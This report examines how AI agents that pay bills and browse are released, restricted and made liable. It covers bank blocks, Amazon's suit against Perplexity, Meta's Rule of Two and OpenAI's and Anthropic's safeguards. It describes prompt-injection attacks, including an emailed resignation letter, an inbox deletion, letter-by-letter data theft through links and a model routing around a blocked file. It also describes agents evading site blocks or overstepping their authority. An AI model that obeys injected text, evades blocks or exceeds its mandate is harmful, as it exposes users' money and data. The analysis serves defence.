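A single attack on many customers would be harder to insure. In one of Hua and colleagues' examples, the provider deposits enough to pay ten claims. If a thief fooled thousands of agents on the same day, the first ten valid claims would use up the deposit, and the rest would have to wait for the provider to add more.

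### Do makers ship too much because others bear the loss?

The makers of agents choose which abilities to release, while users, banks and merchants may bear most of the losses. Economists would expect such makers to spend too little on safety. The earlier estimate was $4 million a year in losses across one million customers. If confirming every new payee cost the maker $1 million a year and prevented three quarters of those losses, a maker that refunded its customers would save $3 million in refunds and come out $2 million ahead. A maker that left the losses with its customers would be $1 million worse off, unless the extra safety brought in business.

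Reputation might give companies some incentive to prevent bad payments. A company that sells agents depends on people trusting them with money, and a single week of failures could cost it far more than $4 million. After a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund. But the incentive is strongest for dramatic failures. A household that loses $140 to a forged invoice may blame the thief or itself, and other customers will never hear about it.

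Defenders of early release reply that contracts can assign the loss to whoever is best able to prevent it. Card payments are a good precedent, because much of a cardholder's protection in a dispute with a shop comes from the card networks' own rules, which banks and merchants must accept to take part. A network could similarly require the maker of a registered agent to cover the loss when the agent exceeds a signed mandate.

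Contracts are less reassuring when one side writes them alone. Robinhood, an online broker, keeps the money its customers' agents can use in a separate account, with hard spending limits and a one-tap shutoff. But its terms make the customer assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to an article by XOOMAR on the developer site DEV Community. The limits protect the customer, but the liability clause gives Robinhood less reason to improve them. Merchants are not much better placed to bargain. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers and found that many were preparing for agents but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

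The history of online banking suggests that liability changes behaviour. Banks now check customers' browsers, protect their mobile apps and tie logins to particular devices, all in response to specific threats, losses or legal actions. Alisdair Faulkner, who runs the fraud-prevention company Darwinium, argues from the disputes over scams on Zelle, an American payment service, that the rules on accountability need to change before losses grow. His company stands to gain if banks take that advice, but it is cheaper to agree who pays while the losses are small.

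Makers could settle part of the question by promising to refund unapproved payments to new payees, up to the monthly limit. Under the earlier assumptions, this would cost about $4 per customer a year. A maker that considers its agent safe enough to release should be able to afford that. One that finds the promise too risky gives its customers good reason not to use the agent.

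## What happens when agent features are withheld or blocked?

A maker that finds refunds too expensive could leave the payment tool out of its product. A forged invoice could then no longer make the bills agent send money, though it might still fool the householder into paying. How safe it is to withhold the tool depends on what people do instead.

| Who withholds | How | What a determined user can do |
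|---|---|---|
| Maker | Never builds the ability | Use another company's agent |
| Maker | Ships it switched off | Switch it on, perhaps because an attacker suggested it |
| Employer | Blocks the software on work computers | Use a personal phone or laptop |
| Bank or website | Refuses to deal with the agent | Give the agent a password and let it pass as a person |

### Makers that decline

Vivaldi, a Norwegian browser company, announced on its blog in August 2025 that it would not use a language model to chat, summarise pages or suggest how to fill in forms until more rigorous methods existed. Its chief executive, Jon von Tetzchner, said that people should explore the web actively, and that assistants that answer on behalf of websites deprive those sites of visitors. In December 2025, Alex Kontos, who develops the Firefox-based browser Waterfox, ruled out language models for the foreseeable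 future, arguing that users cannot audit what the models do with their data.

These arguments would still apply to a model that resisted every prompt injection attack, because they are mainly about other things. Both browsers are also small, so their refusal gives people who distrust agents an alternative but hardly affects how many agents handle money. OpenAI is much larger, but training its 2025 agent to refuse bank transfers did not keep agents out of bank accounts for long. By the autumn of 2026, banks were blocking Meta's Muse.

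### Gartner's advice to employers

Gartner, a research firm that advises corporate technology departments, published *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* in December 2025. The analysts were Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts, according to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*. They defined an AI browser as one that has a sidebar for summarising or answering questions about the page on screen, and that can navigate websites and complete tasks on them, including sites that require a login.

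Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that several of the Gartner analysts' concerns were about agents that act. A web page could hijack the browser by prompt injection, a phishing site could trick it into giving up passwords, and the browser could reason badly and book the wrong flights at the company's expense. Confidential documents could leave the company even if the browser never acted, because its sidebar sends what is on the screen to the browser maker's servers. The analysts also worried that staff might tell the browser to complete their compulsory security training for them.

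Particle.news' *Gartner Urges CISOs to Block AI Browsers Over Security Risks* reports that Gartner made an exception for organisations that complete a rigorous risk assessment and put strict controls in place. Gartner still wanted these organisations to enforce usage policies, limit what the agent may do and monitor its activity. It also thought that companies with little tolerance for risk might have to keep their blocks for longer, because agents would keep making mistakes regardless of any defences against attackers.

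Critics mostly accepted the risks but opposed a blanket ban. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that such bans rarely last and that companies should assess each AI service separately. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* predicts that the ban will fail because employees under pressure to be productive always find workarounds. It argues that someone who can't use the sidebar will paste the same document into a chatbot in another tab. It also points out that Microsoft, Slack and Google have built agents into ordinary office software, which no company will ban. The article recommends six security products but gives no data on how many employees evade such bans.

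A more serious problem is deciding which browsers the ban covers. Thurrott's *Gartner* notes that Microsoft Edge, which comes with Windows, already meets Gartner's definition, and that Google is adding agent abilities to Chrome. An employer that took the definition literally would have to block the browsers its staff use for everything else. It would do better to switch off particular abilities, such as acting on pages where the employee is logged in, if the browser maker allows this.

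Bans may push use out of sight, but the risk depends on where the use goes. Many companies let only their own managed computers reach their internal systems. An employee who switches to a personal phone can still leak a document by pasting it into a chatbot, but an agent on that phone can't reach the purchasing system. An employer's ban may therefore work fairly well for consequential actions, even if employees ignore it elsewhere. A bank has much less control because it has to let customers in from whatever devices they own.

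### Agents in customers' bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 22 October) that major US banks were detecting AI agents they had not approved inside customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a username and password. Most banks require people to log in themselves, so the agent's access broke their rules even though the customer had agreed to it. Some banks had also tracked agents that phoned call centres or seemed to act independently of the user's instructions.

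In response, Morgan Stanley began blocking third-party agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. Collins (2026), in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, reported on Bank of America's warning the following week.

Canadian banks announced blocks at about the same time. On 27 October Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank, told customers that it would block third-party personal agents from online banking because of concerns about fraud and harm to consumers (PYMNTS, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*, 2026). In a memo to staff after a security review, the bank warned that agents might do things customers did not expect and that somebody might be legally liable for the results, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令*, 2026). An RBC spokesperson acknowledged that the decision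 would disappoint the small share of customers who used such tools. BMO, CIBC and TD also said they would block agents (Lagerquist, *BMO, CIBC, RBC, TD Bank block personal AI agents*, 2026).

All this is good evidence that customers share passwords with agents and that banks dislike it, but weaker evidence of harm. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, who gave no figures for the number of agents or total losses. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. An agent that appears to act independently may also be following an instruction the bank never saw, and Mills reports that many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed the agent's actions.

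That inability is still a good reason to refuse shared passwords. An unfamiliar program that logs in with the right password could be a customer's assistant or a thief's, and a bank that treated every such login as genuine would weaken its defences against ordinary account theft. A password also gives the agent far more access than it needs. The bills agent can lose $200 a month with its separate card account, but with the password to the household's main account it could pay anyone, up to the bank's limits, and might be able to change the contact details the bank uses for warnings.

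### Is the block the cause or the cure?

Banks say they block agents because customers hand over passwords, but customers may do this because the bank gives an agent no other way to pay. Mills found that most banks either allow read-only access or are moving towards it, and they already give such access to budgeting apps such as Quicken. A read-only agent could tell a householder that the water bill is due and that the account has enough money to cover it, but the householder would still need another way to let the agent pay it.

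Budgeting apps once raised the same problem. Many logged in with customers' passwords and copied the figures from the screen, until banks began to offer connections that used a limited access token. The customer could cancel the token without changing the password. Britain and the EU have extended the idea to payments. Banks there have to let licensed companies start a payment without the customer's password, as long as the customer consents, which the customer normally confirms with the bank.

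Forbidding agents can put more money at risk than allowing them with a spending cap, if enough customers get round the ban. Suppose 1,000 customers each have $5,000 in a main account and would let an agent pay bills from a separate account capped at $200 a month. Agents could then lose at most $200,000 in a month. If the bank instead forbids agents altogether, and 950 customers give up on the idea while 50 secretly share the passwords to their main accounts, $250,000 is exposed. In this example, the ban increases the total exposure if more than 40 customers, or 4%, get round it.

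The answer also depends on how many agents the bank detects. If it caught three quarters of the agents that used shared passwords before they could do anything, 160 customers would have to share their passwords before the ban made matters worse. The balances and customer numbers are invented, and the example counts exposed money, which may never be lost. But it suggests that before a bank calls a block a success, it should measure how many customers stop using agents and how many keep using them without telling the bank.

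A block can also favour agents that hide what they are. An agent that announces itself is the easiest to refuse, while one that imitates a person clicking through the website is harder to spot. If agents gain nothing by identifying themselves, their makers have a reason to drop the identification. Visa's scheme, in which registered agents sign their requests, creates the opposite incentive because an agent has to identify itself to receive card details.

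The autumn's events are therefore a stronger reason to refuse shared passwords than to refuse agents. Several executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that banks need a middle ground, but that being too permissive was too risky for now. A temporary block is easier to defend if the bank is building a limited payment route. Customers also lose out while they wait, since agents could save them money, as Forster (2026) points out in *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking*.

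### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Banks and websites can refuse an agent by technical means or through the courts, and Amazon has tried both. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon put up a technical barrier against it on 19 August 2025. PPC Land reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got round the barrier. Amazon sued Perplexity that November.

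Amazon argued that an outside application that buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop people using their own assistants and cared more about showing them advertisements than making shopping easier, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome. It was developing its own shopping tools and had begun testing one, "Buy For Me", that purchases products from other companies' websites.

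In March 2026 a federal district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. The law firm Cooley explains the reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation.

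The result depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the customer's computer communicates directly with Amazon. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. They also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence of irreparable harm weak. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

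Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That left the case in the district court, without the injunction or a final judgment on whether Perplexity had done anything wrong.

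The decision gives agents less freedom than the headlines suggested. It covers only the hacking laws and leaves sites free to enforce their terms of service. The judges also said that an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers communicated directly with the website, might be treated differently. Muse may be such an agent, because each instance runs on a virtual machine in the cloud rather than on the customer's computer.

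Amazon blocked Muse the day before filing the new complaint. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that users' passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. That would make it harder for a prompt injection to steal a password, but a hijacked agent could still misuse the account while logged in.

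The idea that the agent is only a tool helped customers in the hacking case, because it meant they could send an assistant to a shop that did not want it. The Ninth Circuit did not decide anything about payment law, but a bank could use the same idea in a dispute over a forged invoice to leave the householder with the loss.

### What happened to Flash

Software makers have withdrawn popular but dangerous features before. Flash was a browser plug-in, an extra program that ran inside web pages, and from the late 1990s it supplied much of the web's animation, games and video. It also had a long series of security holes, which attackers could exploit by getting someone to open a malicious page. Apple never allowed Flash on the iPhone, and in a 2010 open letter Steve Jobs gave poor security as one of several reasons.

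Browser makers first made desktop users click before Flash ran, and later switched it off by default. In 2017 its owner, Adobe, announced that support would end in 2020, and in January 2021 Adobe's player stopped running Flash content. In the more than ten years since Jobs' letter, browsers had gained the ability to play video and run games themselves, using open standards known collectively as HTML5. Most people lost very little, because YouTube and other large sites had switched to HTML5 years earlier.

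Some organisations had not replaced Flash. South Africa's tax authority still had forms that needed it, so in January 2021 it released its own browser to run them. This is a fair example of a ban pushing people to a worse alternative, since taxpayers had to install a special browser to use a plug-in that no longer received security updates. But it was an exception, and the withdrawal succeeded mainly because nearly everyone else had a replacement by then.

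The closest equivalent of Flash for agents may be letting a model click around a bank's website with the customer's password. A narrow payment tool with a cap and a list of approved payees could replace this for most bills and would be much easier to secure. That is a reason to withdraw one way of paying once a better one exists, but it gives little support to withholding payments altogether.

### What happened to Office macros

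Macros are small programs stored inside Word or Excel files. Businesses use them to automate reports and invoices, and criminals have used them to spread malware since the 1990s. In 1999, the Melissa virus spread through emailed Word files and overwhelmed companies' mail systems.

For the next two decades Microsoft relied mostly on settings and warnings. A typical version of Office left macros off and showed a button to enable them, so attackers wrote documents that told the reader to click it, claiming, for example, that an invoice was in a protected format and would not display properly otherwise. Turning a feature off by default gives little protection if the target of an attack can turn it back on with one click. An agent's payment tool would have the same weakness if an attacker could persuade the householder by email to enable it.

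In February 2022, 23 years after the Melissa macro virus, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet, with no button on the warning to override the block. Office identifies these files by a label that Windows attaches to downloads. Microsoft suspended the change in July after customers complained, then resumed it within weeks. Companies can still allow macros from a trusted folder or publisher.

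This is a simple version of what CaMeL does, since ordinary code decides based on where something came from. The trusted folder works much like the household's list of approved payees. Users can still remove the label from a single file through its properties, but this takes more effort than clicking a button, and an attacker has to talk them through it.

Attackers adapted before Microsoft's block on macros was fully in place. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about two thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of disk images, compressed archives and shortcut files rose sharply. Some of these formats did not pass the internet label on to the files inside them. The block did not stop criminals from sending malicious attachments, and taking payment tools away from agents would likewise not stop thieves from sending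 forged invoices to people.

### Where the comparison fails

Most people could do without the dangerous part of Flash and macros. They can watch a video without the plug-in, and read an invoice in Word without running a program hidden in it. But the bills agent has to read the text of an invoice to pay it, and that text is the dangerous part. Blocking everything from the internet would stop the plumber's real invoice along with the forged one.

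The earlier withdrawals were also much easier to coordinate. Adobe owned Flash and Microsoft owns Office, and a handful of companies made nearly all the browsers. No company has comparable control over agents. Stripe's Link alone handles payments for about 200 of them, and anyone can build another on an openly available model. Card networks and banks are better placed to impose a common rule, because most agents that spend ordinary money have to go through them.

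Microsoft had to suspend its macro block because businesses had built their daily work on macros over many years. Few households yet depend on an agent to pay bills, which favours withholding the payment tool now. Leaving it out today would disappoint far fewer people than removing it in ten years.

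## How do product teams decide which agent abilities to ship?

A company that builds an agent to handle bills can decide on each ability separately. It might let the agent read invoices but not pay them, or pay known companies but not write to anyone, and it can revise these choices after release. Much of the published advice is about combinations of abilities, because abilities that are fairly safe alone can be dangerous together.

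### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can write something it will read can tell it to find private data and send it to them. A single tool that reads and answers email provides all three.

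Willison listed more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks. The makers promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route the data left by. They can't do this for someone who connects tools from several companies, because no single maker controls the combination.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent with no way to send a message could still empty an inbox on an attacker's orders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third item to include such harm. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

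- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by making a payment or deleting a file. The context window is the running text that the model reads, and a session ends when the agent restarts with an empty one. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants a person or some other reliable check to supervise the agent. Meta intends the rule to apply until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

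An agent may also swap one property for another partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access.

Each permitted pair can still do harm. The first two columns of this table come from Meta, and the last gives an illustration:

| Properties the agent keeps | Meta's example | What could still go wrong |
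|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that asks a person before it books or pays | The person approves a bad booking without reading it |
| A and C | A research assistant whose browser holds none of the user's logins | A hijacked agent sends a plumber 50 false bookings |
| B and C | A coding agent that reads only material from trusted authors | The agent damages a live system by mistake |

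Meta acknowledges that people may approve requests blindly and that the rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called the rule the best practical advice available while no defence was reliable, but he soon updated the piece to include an objection. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, although an agent with both can do damage without any private data. Willison also recognised that an exception for this combination would make the rule less simple. His objection is correct, but the harm from an agent without private data falls mostly on other people, such as a plumber who loses an afternoon to false bookings that the agent's user might never hear about. Customers are therefore unlikely to press for a fix.

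### Applying the rule to the bills agent

The bills agent has all three properties. It reads email from anyone, has access to an inbox and a card account, and moves money. The company building it could try to remove any one of them.

Meta suggests that an email agent could avoid untrustworthy input by reading only messages from trusted senders, which for the household would be the phone company, the water company and the plumber. But the forged invoice may come from the plumber's own mailbox, and this filter would let it through.

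Giving the agent a separate email address for bills works better, but the card account is still a sensitive system. The rule also treats an account with a $200 limit the same as one holding the family's savings.

The remaining property is the ability to act. Meta treats an email agent as lacking this property if it can write only to trusted recipients, or if a person checks each draft. By the same reasoning, a bill-paying agent would also lack it if it paid confirmed payees automatically and asked the householder before paying anyone else. This reading is lenient, since the agent still moves money every month. It also relies on the householder's approval for unconfirmed payees, where the householder is most likely to be fooled.

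So teams can use the rule to catch a dangerous design early, but it gives them little help in choosing between two designs that pass. Meta's own Muse has all three properties whenever a user connects an inbox and a means of payment. Its users approve the total of each purchase, which is the kind of supervision the rule requires.

Meta expects trouble with agents that work in the background, because stopping to ask a person would defeat their purpose. It is researching whether a second AI system could supervise them instead. That would weaken Meta's claim that the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of attacks, because the supervising model could make mistakes.

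### How much could go wrong before somebody decides?

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, pays more attention to the size of the harm. It uses three measures:

- **Reach** is everything the agent can get at: data, systems, actions and destinations.
- **Effective blast radius** is the harm still possible after all enforced controls.
- **Maximum completed effect** is the most serious outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

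The last measure exposes a weakness in the household's spending limit. The agent can spend $200 in June, and the allowance renews automatically on 1 July. If the householder never reads the card statement, a thief could collect $2,400 over a year. If the householder had to tap their phone to approve each month's allowance, after seeing where last month's money went, the most a thief could take would go back to $200.

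OpenAI gives another example in which a user's approval limits one harm but not another. An agent reads customers' case files and drafts replies, which a person approves before they go out. The approval controls what the replies contain, but the agent has already read the files, and the data might leave by another permitted route. A company therefore also has to limit what the agent reads.

In the guide's best example, which is about overreach, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor may be on the approved list and the price within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a new contract. The agent may decide that the renewal is part of its job, whereas an employee would recognise a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop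 because its rules did not cover the case.

OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require separate approval for new commitments. A company with purchase orders could enforce this fairly easily by refusing any payment that does not match one. Households rarely have purchase orders, but the nearest equivalent might be a record of what each payee normally charges and how often. Any unusual payment could then be held until the householder approves it.

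OpenAI also warns against relying only on a reviewing model to prevent an effect that must never happen automatically.

### Widening an agent's access

OpenAI advises a company's security team to write down, before an agent gets more access, how the agent could fail or be abused, what could influence its decisions and which actions need approval. The team should confirm that someone has approved the extra authority, and that monitoring and recovery still work. It should test tools together as well as separately, and repeat the review if an update lets a read-only connection make changes.

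Suppose the householder wants two changes to the bills agent: a higher limit of $250 a month, and the ability to email companies with questions about their bills. Raising the limit adds only $50 to the most the householder could lose in a month, though it sounds like the riskier change. The email tool would let a hijacked agent send out anything it can read. If the agent still has access to the main inbox, that includes medical letters and password-reset links. The company should examine the email tool much more closely, even though it doesn't look like a financial feature.

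Product teams also need to plan how to take access away, because stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel the credentials it has already passed to another service. If a householder switches off a bill-paying agent, a payment it scheduled last week may still go out.

OpenAI's guide sets no numerical standard for widening access, such as a maximum attack success rate, and leaves that judgement to each company. But it warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work may push people towards less governed alternatives.

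### OpenAI's browser agents

OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, with agent mode in preview for Plus, Pro and Business customers (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*). Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams aimed at people and continued to offer agent mode.

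OpenAI's case for continuing depended on finding attacks before criminals did. It trained a language model to attack the browser agent by trial and error. This model could try an attack in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the attack several times before committing to it. Outside attackers cannot see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked, and had already sent one such update to all Atlas users.

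One attack the program found was an email with instructions for the agent to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI wrote that the agent is designed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email, but did not explain why that safeguard did not stop the letter. It also did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders could not judge how much safer Atlas had become.

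OpenAI asked users to provide part of the protection by keeping the agent logged out of accounts it did not need, giving it narrow instructions and reading confirmation requests carefully. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said it was reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

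Atlas lasted less than a year. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that it would close on 9 August as OpenAI cut side projects. OpenAI kept the agentic browsing and moved it into its ChatGPT desktop app. It has also replaced the older ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*.

ChatGPT Work can use a browser on a remote computer. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* described this browser as working on public websites. By November, the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* also covered sites where the user signs in, and gave reconciling invoices in accounting software as an example of a suitable task. The browser is available on paid plans other than Go, and these are its main rules:

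- ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, unless the user changes the setting.
- It asks for confirmation before a payment, a booking or anything else that is hard to reverse, even on a website the user has already allowed.
- The user types passwords into a separate form that the model cannot see, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing.
- The browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it.

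The persistent session is a worry because an attack next week could use an account the householder signed in to today. A payment would still require confirmation, but reading the account might be enough for the attacker.

The rules for ChatGPT's desktop browser are similar. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks the user before it makes a purchase, deletes data, sends a message, changes account permissions or shares personal information. Instructions from a website cannot authorise these actions. That is the right rule for commands hidden in a website, but OpenAI does not explain how far ordinary code enforces it and how far it depends on the model.

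OpenAI lets ChatGPT users relax some approvals for connected apps. According to *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users can allow one action, allow future low-risk actions or, on some personal accounts, always allow supported actions. OpenAI does not offer the last option for actions that need extra safety review. It also leaves Computer History, which records activity in chosen apps and websites, off by default, according to *Using your computer and browser*.

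### A safer mode for a minority

In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, which uses fixed rules to restrict the network requests that could carry stolen data out of ChatGPT. It does not stop an injected instruction from reaching the model or distorting its answers. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed the design because no AI system decides what to block. But he also pointed out that the existence of Lockdown Mode implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data from a determined thief.

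Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said the mode reduces usefulness somewhat, so it is for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they do or what data they handle.

That is a defensible way to divide customers if people know which group they belong to. A journalist with confidential sources probably does, but an ordinary person whose inbox can be used to reset the password to every other account may not feel like a high-risk user and is unlikely to look for the setting.

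### Anthropic's staged release of Claude in Chrome

In August 2025, Anthropic began a pilot of a Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers and said that it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release (Anthropic, *Claude for Chrome*). In one test described in eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, a fake email told Claude to delete all the user's messages "for security reasons", and Claude did. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and about half as often with the pilot's safeguards. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) doubted that anyone could build such an extension safely, but gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

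During the Claude in Chrome pilot, Claude had to ask before making a purchase, and Anthropic blocked it from financial websites, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A year later, Anthropic extended the product to every paid plan (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). Claude could then act without asking about each step, and a classifier checked every action.

Yet Anthropic made the rules stricter for some of the most harmful actions. The August 2026 version of the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* forbids purchases, whatever permissions the user has given. It forbids permanent deletion too, which the June version allowed with the user's permission, so the fake email from the pilot should no longer be able to trick Claude into erasing an inbox. The guide also bars Claude in Chrome from creating accounts, trading investments, handling card details or following instructions found in emails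 and web pages.

The bills agent could not work under these rules. Claude could find the plumber's invoice and help the householder get ready to pay it, but the householder would have to make the payment. If Anthropic applied the rule about emailed instructions literally, it might cover even a request to pay a genuine bill.

It is unclear how firmly Anthropic can enforce these bans. Ordinary code cannot reliably recognise a purchase made by clicking, so the bans probably depend in part on the model and the classifier. That would make them weaker than not giving the agent a payment tool.

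Before general release, Anthropic cut the success rate of known attacks to under 0.08% in its own tests with Opus 4.8, but its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that the risk is "still non-zero". The permissions guide advises people to supervise the agent closely, or switch back to approving each action, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

Anthropic has been more willing to turn on a browser with less access. In August it added such a browser to Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, and turned it on by default, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude now has its own browser*. Unlike the Chrome extension, which uses the customer's existing logins, this browser is separate from the customer's own tabs and logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*.

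### Reading bank accounts without paying from them

Anthropic set a similar limit for financial accounts in November. *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) describes a test version, for paying customers in the United States, that reads balances and up to two years of transactions but cannot move money. Customers sign in to their bank through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, so Claude never sees the password.

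For the household, this feature could usefully detect that the water company had charged twice, but it could not pay the plumber's invoice, whether real or forged. A bank statement still contains text that other people wrote, such as the reference on an incoming payment. A stranger could send the householder one cent with a misleading note attached. Read-only access would prevent Claude from making a payment, but Claude might still repeat the false note to someone who can.

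OpenAI also started with read-only bank access, in May, but by November its ChatGPT Wallet let agents buy things. Both companies accept that prompt injection remains a risk, but they have made different decisions about purchases. Better evidence about attacks alone might not lead them to the same decision, because they may also disagree about how much agent purchases are worth to their customers.

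Employers get an extra say in which features their staff can use. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November show that individual plans got Claude's ability to send files to connected apps as it rolled out, while organisations got it only if an owner turned it on. But a feature that is off by default may not stay off. Anthropic introduced a new version of its projects feature to organisations on 30 November and planned to start turning it on for eligible teams on 9 December unless an owner chose to keep it disabled, so an administrator who was away for those nine days could miss the chance to decide beforehand.

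### Abilities that looked harmless

Teams can also misjudge what an ability does. Willison's collection describes three cases from large companies in which data could leak through something that did not look like a way to send it.

Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared as links on a page it had already opened. This stopped attackers from getting Claude to send them private data by writing it into a new address. Ayush Paul got round the restriction by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet. He used the site to instruct Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter, and he could see each letter from the link Claude opened. Paul extracted a name, a home city and an employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

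Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's inbox without approval, and these emails could expose the user's files to an attacker even though the user was the only recipient. An email could contain images that loaded from the attacker's server when the user opened it, and the image addresses could include download links for those files.

Google's programming tool, Antigravity, blocked direct access to certain private files, so its Gemini model read one through the command line instead. The tool's browser could open only approved websites, but these included one where anyone could set up a page to collect data. Google had publicly listed data theft and malicious code execution through prompt injection as known problems with Antigravity. It was working on fixes but had already released the product.

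A team that labelled these abilities "read a web page", "email the user" and "open an approved site" would probably have approved all three. Testing the tools in combination, as OpenAI recommends, would have been more likely to reveal the leaks, though any team might have failed to anticipate Paul's alphabet.

### Sorting the abilities

The table below sorts six abilities by how easily the household could undo a mistake and what it could lose if no spending cap or list of payees applied. The last column describes the OpenAI and Anthropic products discussed above.

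| Ability | Can a mistake be undone? | Largest loss to the household | Usual treatment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Not once private data has leaked | The privacy of everything the agent can open | Allowed after the user connects an account or approves a site |
| Draft | Yes, until somebody uses the draft | Whatever the user loses by trusting it | Allowed |
| Send | Rarely | Anything the agent can read, sent to anyone | ChatGPT asks first; Claude in Chrome may proceed after an automatic check |
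| Buy | Often, through a return or card dispute | The card's credit limit | ChatGPT asks first; Claude in Chrome may not buy |
| Transfer | Seldom, unless the bank can recover the money | The account balance, up to the bank's limits | Bank connections are read-only; ChatGPT's browser asks before any payment |
| Change credentials | Sometimes, after a long recovery process | Every account that depends on them | ChatGPT asks before changing account permissions; Claude asks before granting access and may not create accounts |

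Product teams don't restrict abilities strictly according to how much harm they can do. Claude in Chrome isn't allowed to buy a $10 phone cable, which the user could return, but in automatic mode it can send an email, which the user can't take back and which might contain a medical letter.

Makers have sensible reasons to treat purchases more strictly than email. A financial loss is easy to notice and to blame on the maker, and an agent that had to ask before sending any email would be much less useful to office workers. But few people realize that replying to a message can be more dangerous than making a purchase, so the maker has to account for that risk.

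A spending cap or a separate billing address would reduce the losses in the table, so the same ability may be fit to release in one product but not in another.

### What counts as safe enough?

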